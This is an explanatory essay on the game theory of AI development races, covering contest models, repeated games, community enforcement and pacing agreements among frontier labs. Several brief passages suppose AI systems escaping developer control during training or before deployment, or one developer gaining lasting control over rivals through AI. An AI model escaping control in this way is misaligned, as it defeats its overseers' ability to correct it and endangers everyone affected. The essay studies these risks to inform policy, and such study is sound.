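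At that equilibrium, no player wants to go slightly further than the rest. Going further raises its chance of winning at the rate α(N − 1)/(N²x), and winning is worth π if no disaster happens. It also adds danger at the rate F′(x), and a disaster costs the player 1 plus the π/N that it could otherwise expect to win. A small step therefore doesn't pay if

(1 − F) · α(N − 1)π/(N²x) ≤ F′ · (1 + π/N).

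If risk rises in proportion to x, and q is the probability of disaster, this becomes

q/(1 − q) ≥ απ(N − 1)/(N² + Nπ).

The right-hand side falls as players are added, as long as a disaster would hurt a player more than winning would help. A small lead is less likely to beat nine rivals than one, but a disaster is equally bad for the player who causes it in either case. With π = 0.1 and α = 3, the formula gives a risk of 6.7 per cent for two players and 2.6 per cent for ten.

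But the formula covers only small steps. Suppose all ten players accept a risk of 2.6 per cent, and one of them jumps to 6 per cent. Its chance of winning if there is no disaster rises from 10 to 58 per cent, and its average loss falls from 0.016 to 0.006. So 2.6 per cent is not an equilibrium. Polborn's own Proposition 2 sets the right condition, that no player should gain by choosing any larger x. The table gives the lowest risk that meets this condition, assuming players could go far enough to make any of these jumps.

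| Players | α = 3: small steps only | α = 3: any step | α = 30: small steps only | α = 30: any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 34.4% |
| 14 | 1.9% | 2.9% | 16.5% | 32.8% |

The risk is still highest with two players, but adding players reduces it by less, especially when a small lead is decisive. Going from two players to ten halves the risk at α = 3 but cuts it by less than a fifth at α = 30. The risk falls with more players throughout this table, but Polborn's proof that additional players never make the safest equilibrium riskier relies on the small-step condition, so it doesn't cover every case.

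If players value winning more than they fear disaster, a third competitor can raise the risk and a fourth can lower it slightly. At π = 3 and α = 3, the risk is 47 per cent with two players, 50 per cent with three and 49 per cent with four. Polborn considers such preferences unlikely. Even at π = 1, a player would accept an even chance of disaster for an even chance of the prize.

A more realistic exception is a newcomer that is keener to win than the others. The player with the highest π determines the equilibrium, however cautious the others are. Suppose α is 3 and a third player with π = 0.2 joins two players with π = 0.1. The risk rises from 6.7 to 11.1 per cent. Adding more players with π = 0.1 would lower it again, but it would take nine players in all to bring it back to about 6.7 per cent. So one reckless developer can add more risk than several ordinary ones remove.

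### Whose carelessness counts

The two models that Polborn worked on differ in several ways, but changing one assumption in the simple example is enough to reverse the effect of another competitor. The payoffs and chances of winning stay the same, but the risk of disaster now equals the largest share that any competitor spends on speed, rather than the share that the winner spends.

A developer that spends slightly more on speed than the rest then adds to the danger whether or not it wins. Each unit of risk costs it 3 plus the 1/n that it could expect from the prize, where before it cost 4/n. The gain from speed is the same, and the balance becomes

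z/(1 − z) = 2(n − 1)/(n(3n + 1)).

| Developers | Risk if the winner's carelessness counts | Risk if the least careful developer's counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 29% | 9.1% |
| 14 | 32% | 4.8% |

(The last figure allows for large jumps; with small steps alone it would be 4.1 per cent.) In both columns, adding developers reduces the gain from a small lead. In the first column, the chance that a developer's own carelessness will matter falls even faster, so the danger grows. In the second, any developer that goes further than the rest bears the full effect of the added risk, so the danger shrinks.

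The column that suits AI depends on how a disaster would begin. If the main danger is that the first superintelligent system escapes control and prevents any other from appearing, the winner's precautions matter most. If a system could escape from any leading laboratory during training or testing, losing developers are dangerous too. But the second column also assumes that all the systems share one hidden limit, so that several developers at the same level are no more dangerous than one. That is plausible if the developers use nearly the same methods and their systems would all fail for the same reason. If the systems could fail for different reasons, each developer would add a separate danger.

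Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that when both sides' precautions contribute to safety, the race becomes more dangerous the more the eventual loser's precautions matter compared with the winner's. The loser is usually the weaker side, which cuts more corners, and each side also relies on the other's precautions. A developer's carelessness can therefore add more danger without the developer becoming more careful, because its caution depends on how much of that added danger it bears.

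### A new rival or a divided one

Splitting one company into two has a different effect from adding a company that brings its own chips and researchers. Suppose two developers have 50 units of resources each and behave as in the fixed-pool example. Each spends 40 on safety. If the same 100 units are divided equally among five developers, each spends only about 14 on safety. Unless they share their safety research, the winner has much less to rely on. If three new developers instead bring 50 units each, every developer spends about 36 on safety, but total spending on speed rises from 20 to about 71, so AGI probably arrives much sooner.

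Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that each laboratory keeps its own computing power when others join. The model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe can start at any laboratory and would destroy every laboratory's future profits. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Reaching the end point earlier improves its chance of a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research.

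Gan first assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of laboratories, so each of three laboratories accounts for a third of it. A laboratory will accept a month's delay only if it lowers the industry's hazard, which is the risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period, by at least a certain amount. When the risk is small, a fall of 0.01 in the hazard lowers the probability of catastrophe by roughly one percentage point. The required reduction rises with the number of laboratories, because each counts a smaller part of the danger as its own and has more rivals to win the prize from.

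| Laboratories | Fall in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.083 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.106 | 95% | 81% |

Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model so that three laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability. The levels in the table are therefore not forecasts. The differences between rows are more informative, though they also depend on these starting points.

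If each laboratory instead brings a fixed danger, another competitor doesn't always make the others less careful. Gan's formula gives the required fall in hazard as 0.075 for two laboratories, 0.083 for three, 0.080 for four and 0.075 for five. Each laboratory in a group of five is therefore as careful as each in a group of two, but the five together carry two and a half times the hazard. In Gan's calculations for one to five laboratories, the total risk rises each time one joins, even when each of them slows down.

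The number of laboratories also affects whether the others slow down when one does. In this model, a small slowdown by one of n laboratories makes its rivals slow down only if the prize is more than n(n − 2) times what each laboratory would be worth without winning. Gan sets the prize at three times that value, so a rival slows down if there are two laboratories, doesn't react if there are three, and speeds up if there are four. Larger slowdowns have more effect. If one of three laboratories almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This is 27 per cent of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve.

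The number of competitors would stop mattering if every laboratory immediately published its findings on capability. No laboratory could get ahead, and each one's research would speed up all of them equally, so each would choose the pace that was best for the whole group. In practice, publication takes time and is rarely complete, and rivals abroad could read the findings without sharing their own.

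### How much a small lead is worth

Adding a developer often affects the danger less than changing how much a slight lead improves a developer's chance of winning. In the fixed-pool example, the chance of winning is proportional to the square of the share spent on speed, and the risk with two developers is 20 per cent. If the chance were proportional to the share itself, the risk would be 11 per cent with two developers and still only 19 per cent with fourteen.

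Similarly, in Gan's model, halving the value of a head start lowers the risk among three laboratories from 75 to 49 per cent, while removing one laboratory lowers it to 53 per cent. Either doubling that value or adding a fourth laboratory raises the risk to 81 per cent. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

In Polborn's model, having more competitors has no benefit if a lead is decisive enough. Every developer then takes the greatest risk the technology allows, even if the prize is worth very little compared with the loss from a disaster, so adding developers doesn't change the risk.

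It is still uncertain how decisive a lead in AI would be. Leads have not lasted long so far, which suggests that a small one is worth little. But they could last longer if AI takes over most AI research, and developers would then have more reason to cut corners even if no new competitor had joined the race.

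## Repeated games and punishment by the community

In most of the contests so far, the players meet only once. AI developers compete again with every new generation of models, so a developer that moves too fast this year may face less restrained rivals next year. Economists model this as a repeated game, in which the same players play the same game every period and can respond to what happened earlier.

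The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the future matters to the players. A payoff of 1 received one period from now is worth δ today. The discount factor is low if the players are impatient, if the game may end soon, or if each period is long.

### The threat to stop holding back

Suppose each of n players decides in every period whether to hold back or race. Holding back lowers a player's payoff by 1 and produces a benefit of 1.5, which all n players share equally. If everyone holds back, each gets 0.5 per period. A player who races instead avoids the loss of 1 and gives up only its own share of the benefit, 1.5/n. If the game is played only once, everyone therefore races and gets 0.

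In the repeated game, the players can use a strategy called grim trigger: hold back until anyone races, then race forever. A player who races now gains 1 − 1.5/n once and loses 0.5 in every later period, a loss worth 0.5δ/(1 − δ) today. It holds back if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which requires

δ ≥ (n − 1.5) / (1.5(n − 1)).

| Players | One-time gain from racing | Discount factor needed |
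|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The threat is credible because once everyone else is racing, no player can do better than to race too. Larger groups need more patience, but the patience required never exceeds two-thirds. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of this field, Wolitzky (2022) sees no obvious reason why large groups should find cooperation harder as long as everyone can see what everyone else does.

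A period represents the time the other players take to notice a violation and react. Suppose a payoff loses 5 per cent of its value for each month it is delayed. Two players can then sustain restraint if each would notice the other's racing within 21 months, while five players must notice it within ten months.

Under grim trigger, if one of five players races, the other four also lose 0.5 per period forever. Since everyone would gain by calling off the punishment, they may well renegotiate it. The four could instead expel the violator. If they can keep the benefits of their restraint to themselves, each still gets 0.5 and the violator gets 0. This requires the same discount factor as grim trigger, but the punishers lose nothing.

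### Why three players need an extra condition

Grim trigger is one of many strategies that can sustain cooperation. The folk theorem describes which payoffs patient players can sustain when they may use any strategy. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs in which each gets more than its minimax payoff. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, so the players would carry out every threat in it.

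If either player deviates, both switch for a fixed number of periods to the actions that hurt the other most, and then return to cooperation. A deviation during the punishment restarts it. Earlier theorists had used a chain of ever longer punishments, each aimed at players who refused to carry out the one before. That works if players value the distant future as much as the present. With discounting, a very long punishment isn't much worse than a fairly long one, so the threat of a longer punishment may not be enough to make players carry out the shorter one.

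With three or more players, there may be no set of actions that punishes everyone at once. Fudenberg and Maskin's solution is to punish only the deviator and later reward the players who carried out the punishment. This requires an outcome that is slightly better for the punishers but not for the deviator. They therefore assume full dimensionality, which means the players' payoffs can vary independently.

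Their counterexample shows that the folk theorem can fail without this assumption. Each of three players chooses one of two options. Each gets 1 if all three choose the same option and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options, so the folk theorem would allow any average payoff above 0. But no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average below one quarter, however patient the players are.

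To see why, suppose each player chooses its option with some probability. Two of the three must each choose the same option with probability at least one half, so the third can match them both with probability at least one quarter. Let α be the lowest average payoff in any equilibrium. In the first period of that equilibrium, some player could get at least 1/4 by deviating, and it could expect at least α per period afterwards. Deviating can't raise a player's payoff in equilibrium, so α ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δα, and therefore α ≥ 1/4. The other two can't push the deviator's payoff lower because they suffer exactly as much as it does, and nobody can reward them for punishing it without rewarding the deviator too.

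Players whose interests coincide completely can all choose the same option without threats, which makes the example less worrying for restraint. The problem is more serious when two allies belong to a larger group that needs threats. If B and C always have the same payoffs, the group can't punish B without punishing C, and it can't threaten C with something worse for refusing to help punish B.

Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, showed that the theorem holds as long as no two players have equivalent payoffs, meaning that one player's payoffs are never just the other's on a different scale. Three firms that divide a fixed market meet this condition because no two of them always gain and lose together, although they fail the older condition because any two shares determine the third.

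Under this condition, the players can choose a long-run outcome for each player that the player likes less than the outcomes chosen for the others. If B deviates, the rest hold B to its minimax payoff for a while and then move to B's outcome. If C refuses to help punish B, C becomes the target and ends up with C's outcome, which C likes less than B's. A condition on pairs of players is enough because an equilibrium only has to deter one player at a time, first the original deviator and then any single punisher who might refuse. Abreu and colleagues also proved that the folk theorem needs their condition in any game where no two players can be held to their worst payoffs at the same time.

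### Punishment by strangers

These results assume that every player sees what every other player does. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), Michihiro Kandori considered a community in which players are paired at random in every period to play a prisoner's dilemma. They don't recognise their partners or see what happens in other pairs. A player who cheats someone will probably not meet the same person in the next period, so any punishment has to come mostly from people the player didn't cheat, which is called community enforcement.

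Kandori's contagion strategy works as follows.

1. Everyone starts by cooperating.
2. A player who cheats or meets a cheat defects against every partner from the next period on.
3. Those partners start defecting too, and so do the people they meet.
4. Before long, the original cheat's own partners are defecting.

The number of defectors grows exponentially at first, so a cheater is punished fairly soon even in a large community. Suppose four players each get 1 when both partners cooperate, 1.2 for cheating a cooperator, −0.1 for being cheated and 0 when both defect. Contagion then deters the first act of cheating if the discount factor δ is at least 0.33, compared with 0.17 for two players who always meet each other.

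The strategy's weak point is that a player who has just been cheated may gain by not following it. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and that A cheats B in the first period. In the second, B may meet C while A meets and cheats D. If B follows the strategy and cheats C, B gets 1.2 now and nothing later, because everyone is then defecting. If B cooperates with C once more, B gets 1 now and C remains trusting. B then has a one in three chance of meeting and cheating C in the third period, which is worth 0.36 today. The total is 1.36, more than the 1.2 from cheating immediately. B would lose 0.1 by cooperating if B met A again instead of C, but on average B still gains by waiting.

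So B would rather not pass the punishment on immediately. The contagion strategy is a Nash equilibrium if players are patient, but it can fail the stricter test that players would carry out their threats given what they believe. In this example, it passes if the loss from being cheated is at least 0.32. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, notes that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the community grows. A single mistake also eventually destroys cooperation throughout the community.

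Glenn Ellison fixed the strategy in 1994 by making the punishment milder. After every period, all the players see the same random number, which determines whether they continue any punishment or forgive everything and start again. In the example, the punishment should continue with probability 0.37, which makes a player who has seen only cooperation exactly indifferent between cheating and cooperating. For B, the chance to cheat C later is worth only 0.13, because the players will probably have forgiven everything by then. Waiting is worth 1.13 and defecting 1.2, so B defects.

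The repair works because an extra defector matters less when others are already spreading defection. A punishment only just severe enough to stop the first player from starting the contagion is therefore too mild to make a later player want to slow it down.

Ellison also found a way to do without the random number. The players can split the repeated game into ten separate games, with the first played in periods 1, 11, 21 and so on, the second in periods 2, 12, 22 and so on. A defection in one game has no effect on the other nine. Successive rounds of each game are ten periods apart, so the discount factor between them is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, just above the 0.33 needed to deter the first act of cheating.

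Contagion suits the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always the best reply in a single round. It works less well between buyers and sellers. A buyer who has received one bad product has little reason to stop buying, because the next seller is probably honest. Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, nevertheless proved a folk theorem whose only restriction on the game is full dimensionality. The players need no records, communication or shared random number.

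Wolitzky explains how players can have individual incentives even when they are anonymous. Suppose one player is meant to defect for a long stretch while everyone else cooperates. If a second player also defects, the others will meet defection about twice as often as they should, and over enough periods they will notice.

### Players who always defect

Wolitzky, who helped prove that theorem, thinks it is probably too optimistic about real communities because it assumes that everyone plays the equilibrium. An earlier paper, *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky 2020), allows for players who always take the same action. If each player has even a small independent chance of being someone who always defects, cooperation in a large anonymous community collapses, however patient the other players are.

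Any player can imitate one who always defects. In a large community where the number of such players is uncertain, one more defector barely changes how the others behave. The imitator therefore gets nearly the same treatment as everyone else, without giving up any payoff to cooperate. An equilibrium strategy must earn at least as much as this imitation, which it can do only by defecting almost all the time.

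Recognising one's partners helps if the same pairs meet often, since each pair can then use grim trigger on its own. If the pairs seldom meet, recognition alone is not enough, but gossip can restore cooperation, because a player who tells each partner what it thinks of everybody else passes on more information in a larger community. Similarly, Kandori's second result is that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes systematically with its behaviour.

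People must also be willing to report honestly. Wolitzky gives the example of eBay, which once let buyers and sellers rate each other. Sellers tended to answer bad ratings with bad ratings, so cheated buyers had a reason to keep quiet. In 2008, eBay changed its system so that buyers could rate sellers without risking a bad rating in return.

Persistent defectors are a problem even in a small group where everyone is known. In the five-player game at the start of this section, suppose one player always races and the other four agree to ignore it. Each of the four gets 0.2 per period by holding back, and they need a discount factor of 0.78 instead of 0.58 to sustain restraint. With two such defectors, the other three would each get −0.1 by holding back, so no threat could make restraint worthwhile.

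### False alarms

Observers also make mistakes. If each player who holds back has a 1 per cent chance of appearing to race in any period, the chance of at least one false alarm in that period is 2 per cent with two players and 18 per cent with twenty. Under grim trigger, twenty players who all hold back would on average fall into permanent racing after five or six periods.

Players value restraint less when they expect a false alarm to lead to punishment that harms everyone. With two players, this raises the discount factor needed to sustain restraint only from 0.33 to 0.34, but with twenty it raises it from 0.65 to 0.79. With 42 or more players, restraint cannot be sustained however patient the players are. If the group instead expels only the player who seems to have raced, a false alarm harms only that player. The discount factor needed is then 0.66 for twenty players and 0.67 for a thousand.

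A more forgiving rule would make mistaken punishment rarer, but it would also let most lone violators escape. Suppose twenty players all start racing only if at least three of them seem to have raced in the same period. They would punish without cause about once in a thousand periods. But a player who really raced alone would set off the punishment only if at least two others falsely seemed to have raced in the same period, so it would escape more than 98 per cent of the time.

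In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) proved that this dilemma is general. When each player's actions are subject to independent noise, collective punishment can sustain cooperation only if patience grows roughly exponentially with the size of the group. A punishment that falls on everyone has to be rare, or it destroys the value of cooperating, but when it is rare, one player's behavior almost never decides whether it happens.

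Punishing individuals is far more effective but also has limits. Sugaya and Wolitzky divide the information the group receives each period about its members' actions by the number of members. If this information per player is very small compared with 1 − δ, no strategy can sustain cooperation. Cooperation becomes possible, under suitable monitoring, when it is large enough. The gap between these two conditions grows only with the logarithm of the number of players.

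A single figure, such as a market price or pollution level, carries about the same amount of information however many people contribute to it, so it becomes less useful as the group grows. A rating for each member doesn't have this problem. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that random audits, which reveal exactly what a few members did, are close to the best possible use of limited information.

The opening game illustrates this. Suppose auditors check randomly chosen players in each period, and the group permanently expels anyone they catch racing.

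| Players | Audits per period | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.90 |

One audit per period gives each of twenty players only a 5 per cent chance of getting caught. Four audits raise that chance to 20 per cent, the same as in the group of five, and the patience needed falls most of the way back to that group's level.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's real-world example is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-sanctioned cartel of more than 7,000 producers that accounts for over 90 per cent of Canadian output. It monitors each member's sales, and violators may face searches of their sugar shacks, loss of their syrup, fines, lawsuits and finally seizure of their farms. Fear of a price war doesn't seem to restrain the members. Because the state backs the federation, it is better evidence for targeted punishment than for cooperation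 without a government.

### What happens in the laboratory

In most experiments on group size, a larger group also changes what a player gains by defecting. To avoid this, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, kept the payoffs from full cooperation, full defection and being the only cooperator or defector the same in groups of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. The discount factor needed for grim trigger was therefore also the same at every group size.

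The 142 participants each played 21 games in newly mixed groups. Each game ended at a random time, after a minute on average, and players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. They could see what share of their group was cooperating but not who had defected.

When players could only cooperate or defect, cooperation fell steadily with group size, from 57 per cent of the time in pairs to 13 per cent in groups of nine. Full cooperation was fairly common in groups of two and three and rare in groups of four or more, where most cooperation disappeared within the first minute. Cooperation increased with experience only in the small groups, rising by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 points in groups of three between the first seven games and the last seven.

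The folk theorem can't explain this pattern, since full cooperation was an equilibrium for every group. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the pattern to players not knowing which strategy the others have chosen. Their formula assumes a player thinks each of the others will either use grim trigger or always defect, and it gives the lowest probability of grim trigger at which trying to cooperate is worthwhile. The results for one of the experiment's three sets of payoffs are as follows.

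| Group size | Probability needed for each other player |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 6 | 28% |
| 9 | 45% |

One defector is enough to end cooperation under grim trigger, so a player in a larger group needs more confidence in each of the others. The formula correctly predicts that cooperation is harder in larger groups, but it underestimates the difficulty. It implies that a player in a group of four needs to see only a 12 per cent chance that each of the others will cooperate, yet most such groups failed to cooperate.

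In another version, players could choose any level of cooperation between none and full. They cooperated much less than when they had only two options, even though they could have started cautiously and built up trust. This is discouraging for technology races, in which a developer can always go slightly faster than it promised.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann review other experiments. There was almost no cooperation when each person in a group of 12 in effect played against the average behavior of the whole group, which resembles anonymous matching. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite a 2013 experiment by Gabriele Camera, Marco Casari and Maria Bigoni in which larger groups cooperated less even though everyone could observe behavior. But in an experiment with 1,110 people in groups of 10, 40 and 100, contributions to a public good rose with group size. In another study, letting players talk to one another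 helped them coordinate on cooperation. The laboratory evidence is therefore discouraging mainly for groups that have to cooperate without talking and can punish a defector only by defecting against everyone.

### Repetition, observation and a target

AI developers are few enough to know one another, so they don't face the anonymity that makes contagion necessary. They also compete repeatedly, since each releases new models and raises new money every few months. It is harder for them to observe one another accurately and to aim a punishment at one player.

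Rivals can test a model once it is public, but they can't easily see how fast a developer is training the next one or how much of its computing power goes to safety. Errors would matter even with only fourteen developers. If each had a 1 per cent chance per month of wrongly appearing to break an agreement, a pact enforced by grim trigger would collapse after about eight months on average. Random inspections would work better than a general impression of how fast the industry is moving, and they wouldn't have to cover every developer every month.

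The natural punishment for a developer that races is for all the others to race too. This is collective punishment, the kind that works worst in large groups, and it may endanger the punishers as much as the violator. Developers can rarely exclude a violator from the benefits of restraint, because a slower and safer race protects even those that did not slow down. A targeted punishment has to take away something else, such as chips, customers or a licence to operate. Governments and chip suppliers control most of these, so the developers would need their help. Sabotage is also targeted, but attacking a data centre leaves the attacker far worse off than expelling a player left the others in the opening game.

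A persistent violator might also avoid punishment by changing its name. Wolitzky discusses online markets in which a trader with a bad reputation can leave and return as a newcomer. Such markets can discourage this by treating all newcomers less favourably until they have proved themselves. Researchers at an expelled AI company could similarly start a new one, though replacing the old company's chips would be harder than changing its name.

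### When one player can win for good

All these strategies require that the other players can still punish a violator afterwards. A developer that wins decisively, for example by building a system that gives it lasting control over its rivals, can no longer be punished.

We now add to the five-player example a probability w that a player who races alone wins outright before the others can react. A winner gets 10 in every later period. If the attempt fails, everyone races from then on, which we again assume is worth 0 to each player. Very patient players give almost no weight to the one-time gain, so they compare 0.5 per period from restraint with an average of 10w per period from racing. Restraint therefore holds only if w is at most 5 per cent.

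More patience no longer solves the problem, because it raises the value of a lasting victory as much as the value of lasting restraint. A harsher punishment helps, but only if the attempt fails. Sugaya and Wolitzky note a similar limit to their own result, which assumes that the gain from a single deviation stays bounded as the group grows. The result therefore doesn't cover markets that grow with the number of firms and that one firm can capture entirely by undercutting its rivals.

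The prospect of a victory also weakens restraint before anyone attempts one. If the race has a 40 per cent chance of ending permanently each year, a yearly discount factor of 0.95 falls to an effective 0.57, just below the 0.58 that five players need to sustain restraint under grim trigger.

A known final period is worse still, because restraint then unravels from the last round back to the first, as in a truel with a fixed number of rounds. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a small doubt about the players' rationality can prevent this unravelling. For example, if each player has a 10 per cent chance of being someone who mechanically follows grim trigger, a rational player has a reason to hold back in case the others are all of this kind.

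That reason is much weaker in a larger group. The chance that all the other players are of this kind is one in ten with two players and one in ten thousand with five. In the opening game, Fudenberg and Maskin's proof guarantees restraint until about 20 periods before the end with two players, but only until about 38,000 periods before the end with five. Restraint may last longer than this, but the comparison suggests that larger groups should not rely on this kind of doubt to sustain it.

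Nobody knows when a decisive victory in AI might come, or whether one is possible, so the unravelling argument doesn't apply exactly. The calculation with w is probably the better guide. Because w is the chance of winning before the others react, the speed of their response is especially important. If a developer racing in secret had a 1 per cent chance of winning each month, its rivals would have to discover it and respond within about five months to keep w below 5 per cent.

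## Holding back an AI race by threatening to race

In a repeated game, a developer that speeds up can expect its rivals to speed up too. In several recent models of AI races, this expectation deters developers from speeding up. Nearly all of these models have two players, and only some of their results carry over to three or more.

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought he would. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange.

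Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Amodei called in September for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon supported him. Fudenberg and Koh also cite an open letter, described in its title as a statement from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, that urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the incumbent firms. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether firms that care only about profit could pace AI development without government intervention.

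### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each of two firms chooses how fast to raise its capability, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold rises at a steady speed g, less than 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. If either firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any moment, at a rate called the hazard, and end both firms' profits for good. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because the threshold must first catch up with the firms' capability.

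A firm's profit grows at rate α when it races and shrinks at rate β when its rival races, with α larger than β. Suppose both firms are level with the threshold and the hazard is a constant h whenever the frontier is above it. If they pace, moving at speed g, their profits grow at rate g(α − β) without danger. If they race, profits grow at rate α − β until disaster strikes. With a discount rate of r, each unit of current profit is worth

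- 1 / (r − g(α − β)) if both pace forever
- 1 / (r + h − (α − β)) if both race forever.

Permanent pacing is worth more than mutual racing when h is above (1 − g)(α − β). Below that cutoff, permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium, because a firm that races from a tie always stays at the frontier and so gets at least the value of mutual racing, whatever its rival does.

A second cutoff determines whether racing in every situation can be an equilibrium. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead, level with the threshold, and its rival will race whatever happens. Slowing to speed g lowers the leader's profit growth by (1 − g)α but removes the hazard h for both firms until the rival catches up. If h is above (1 − g)α, the leader slows down even though its rival won't, so racing in every situation is not an equilibrium.

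Fudenberg and Koh's example has α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and r = 3. If one unit of time is ten years, racing raises a firm's profit by 20 per cent a year, a racing rival lowers it by 10 per cent, and the firm discounts the future at 30 per cent a year.

| Hazard | Per year | Which behaviour can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below 5% | Racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
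| Above 1 | Above 10% | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.9, each unit of current profit is worth 0.40 if both firms pace and 0.34 if both race. The firms are again in an assurance game. Both prefer that both pace, but neither can bring this about alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader that slows down for a rival that always races gets 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it races too.

(The paper also covers hazards that grow as the frontier pulls away from safety. It converts them into an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

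Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs. If safety advanced at 60 per cent of full speed instead of 50, the cutoffs would be 4 and 8 per cent a year. Racing everywhere would then no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 9 per cent.

Whether the threat works also depends on how far safety has fallen behind. In the pacing equilibrium, tied firms above the threshold pause only if safety can catch up soon enough. At a constant hazard of 9 per cent a year, the longest pause they would accept is about 15 months, or about 2.8 years if the discount rate is halved. If safety needs longer, they race, because during a long pause they would lose growth while the danger continued. If a group waits until its systems are far ahead of its safety work, the threat may therefore no longer restrain anyone.

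### The threat and how soon it comes

The simplest way to enforce pacing is grim trigger, in which every firm paces until one races, and then all of them race from then on. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent pacing is a subgame-perfect outcome if and only if every firm values it at least as much as mutual racing. The threat is credible because, once a rival is racing, a firm that slows down loses more in profit than it gains in safety.

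Carrying out the threat would be terrible for both firms, because ten years of racing at a hazard of 9 per cent a year brings a 59 per cent chance of disaster. A false alarm could also start the race. The paper's other pacing strategy is more forgiving. If one firm gets slightly ahead, it waits while the other races to catch up, and then both pace again. This works in the same range of hazards, provided both firms can see each other's capabilities.

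In practice, a firm can hide a new model until deployment. If capabilities become visible only after a fixed lag L, a firm could race unseen for that long and keep the lead it built even after its rival started racing. When the hazard is between the lower and upper cutoffs, pacing is sustainable only if L is within a certain limit. Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits for the example, with a constant hazard.

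| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

These limits depend on setting the unit of time to ten years. If profits, discounting and danger all moved five times as fast, the limit of 6.1 years would be about 15 months.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal work. The calculation probably understates the need for this, because in the model a hidden system creates no danger until its owner deploys it. A real one might escape or do harm inside the company before then.

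### Pacing among n firms

Fudenberg and Koh don't calculate the cutoffs for more than two firms, but the case with a constant hazard and instant observation is easy to extend. Let B be the rate at which a firm's profit shrinks when all its rivals race at once. If all n firms pace, each one's profit grows at g(α − B). If one departs from the agreement, the others see it and race immediately, so its profit grows at α − B and everyone faces the hazard. Comparing the two values as before, pacing can hold if

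h ≥ (1 − g)(α − B).

The number of firms affects this condition only by changing B. The upper cutoff is still (1 − g)α, because a leader deciding whether to slow down when its rivals are racing compares the same loss of its own growth with the same danger.

Suppose α is 20 per cent a year and g is one half. If a third firm takes customers only from the second, B may stay at 10 per cent, and pacing still needs a hazard of at least 5 per cent a year. If the third firm raises B to 15 per cent, a hazard of 2.5 per cent is enough. In that case, more competition makes restraint easier to sustain, because a race among more rivals is a worse punishment. The temptation to race is the same for any B, since a firm that speeds up while its rivals keep pacing adds (1 − g)α to its growth.

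A lag does not reverse this effect in the example. At a hazard of 6 per cent, raising B from 10 to 15 per cent extends the longest tolerable lag from 11 months to 2.2 years, if all the rivals see the violation at the same time.

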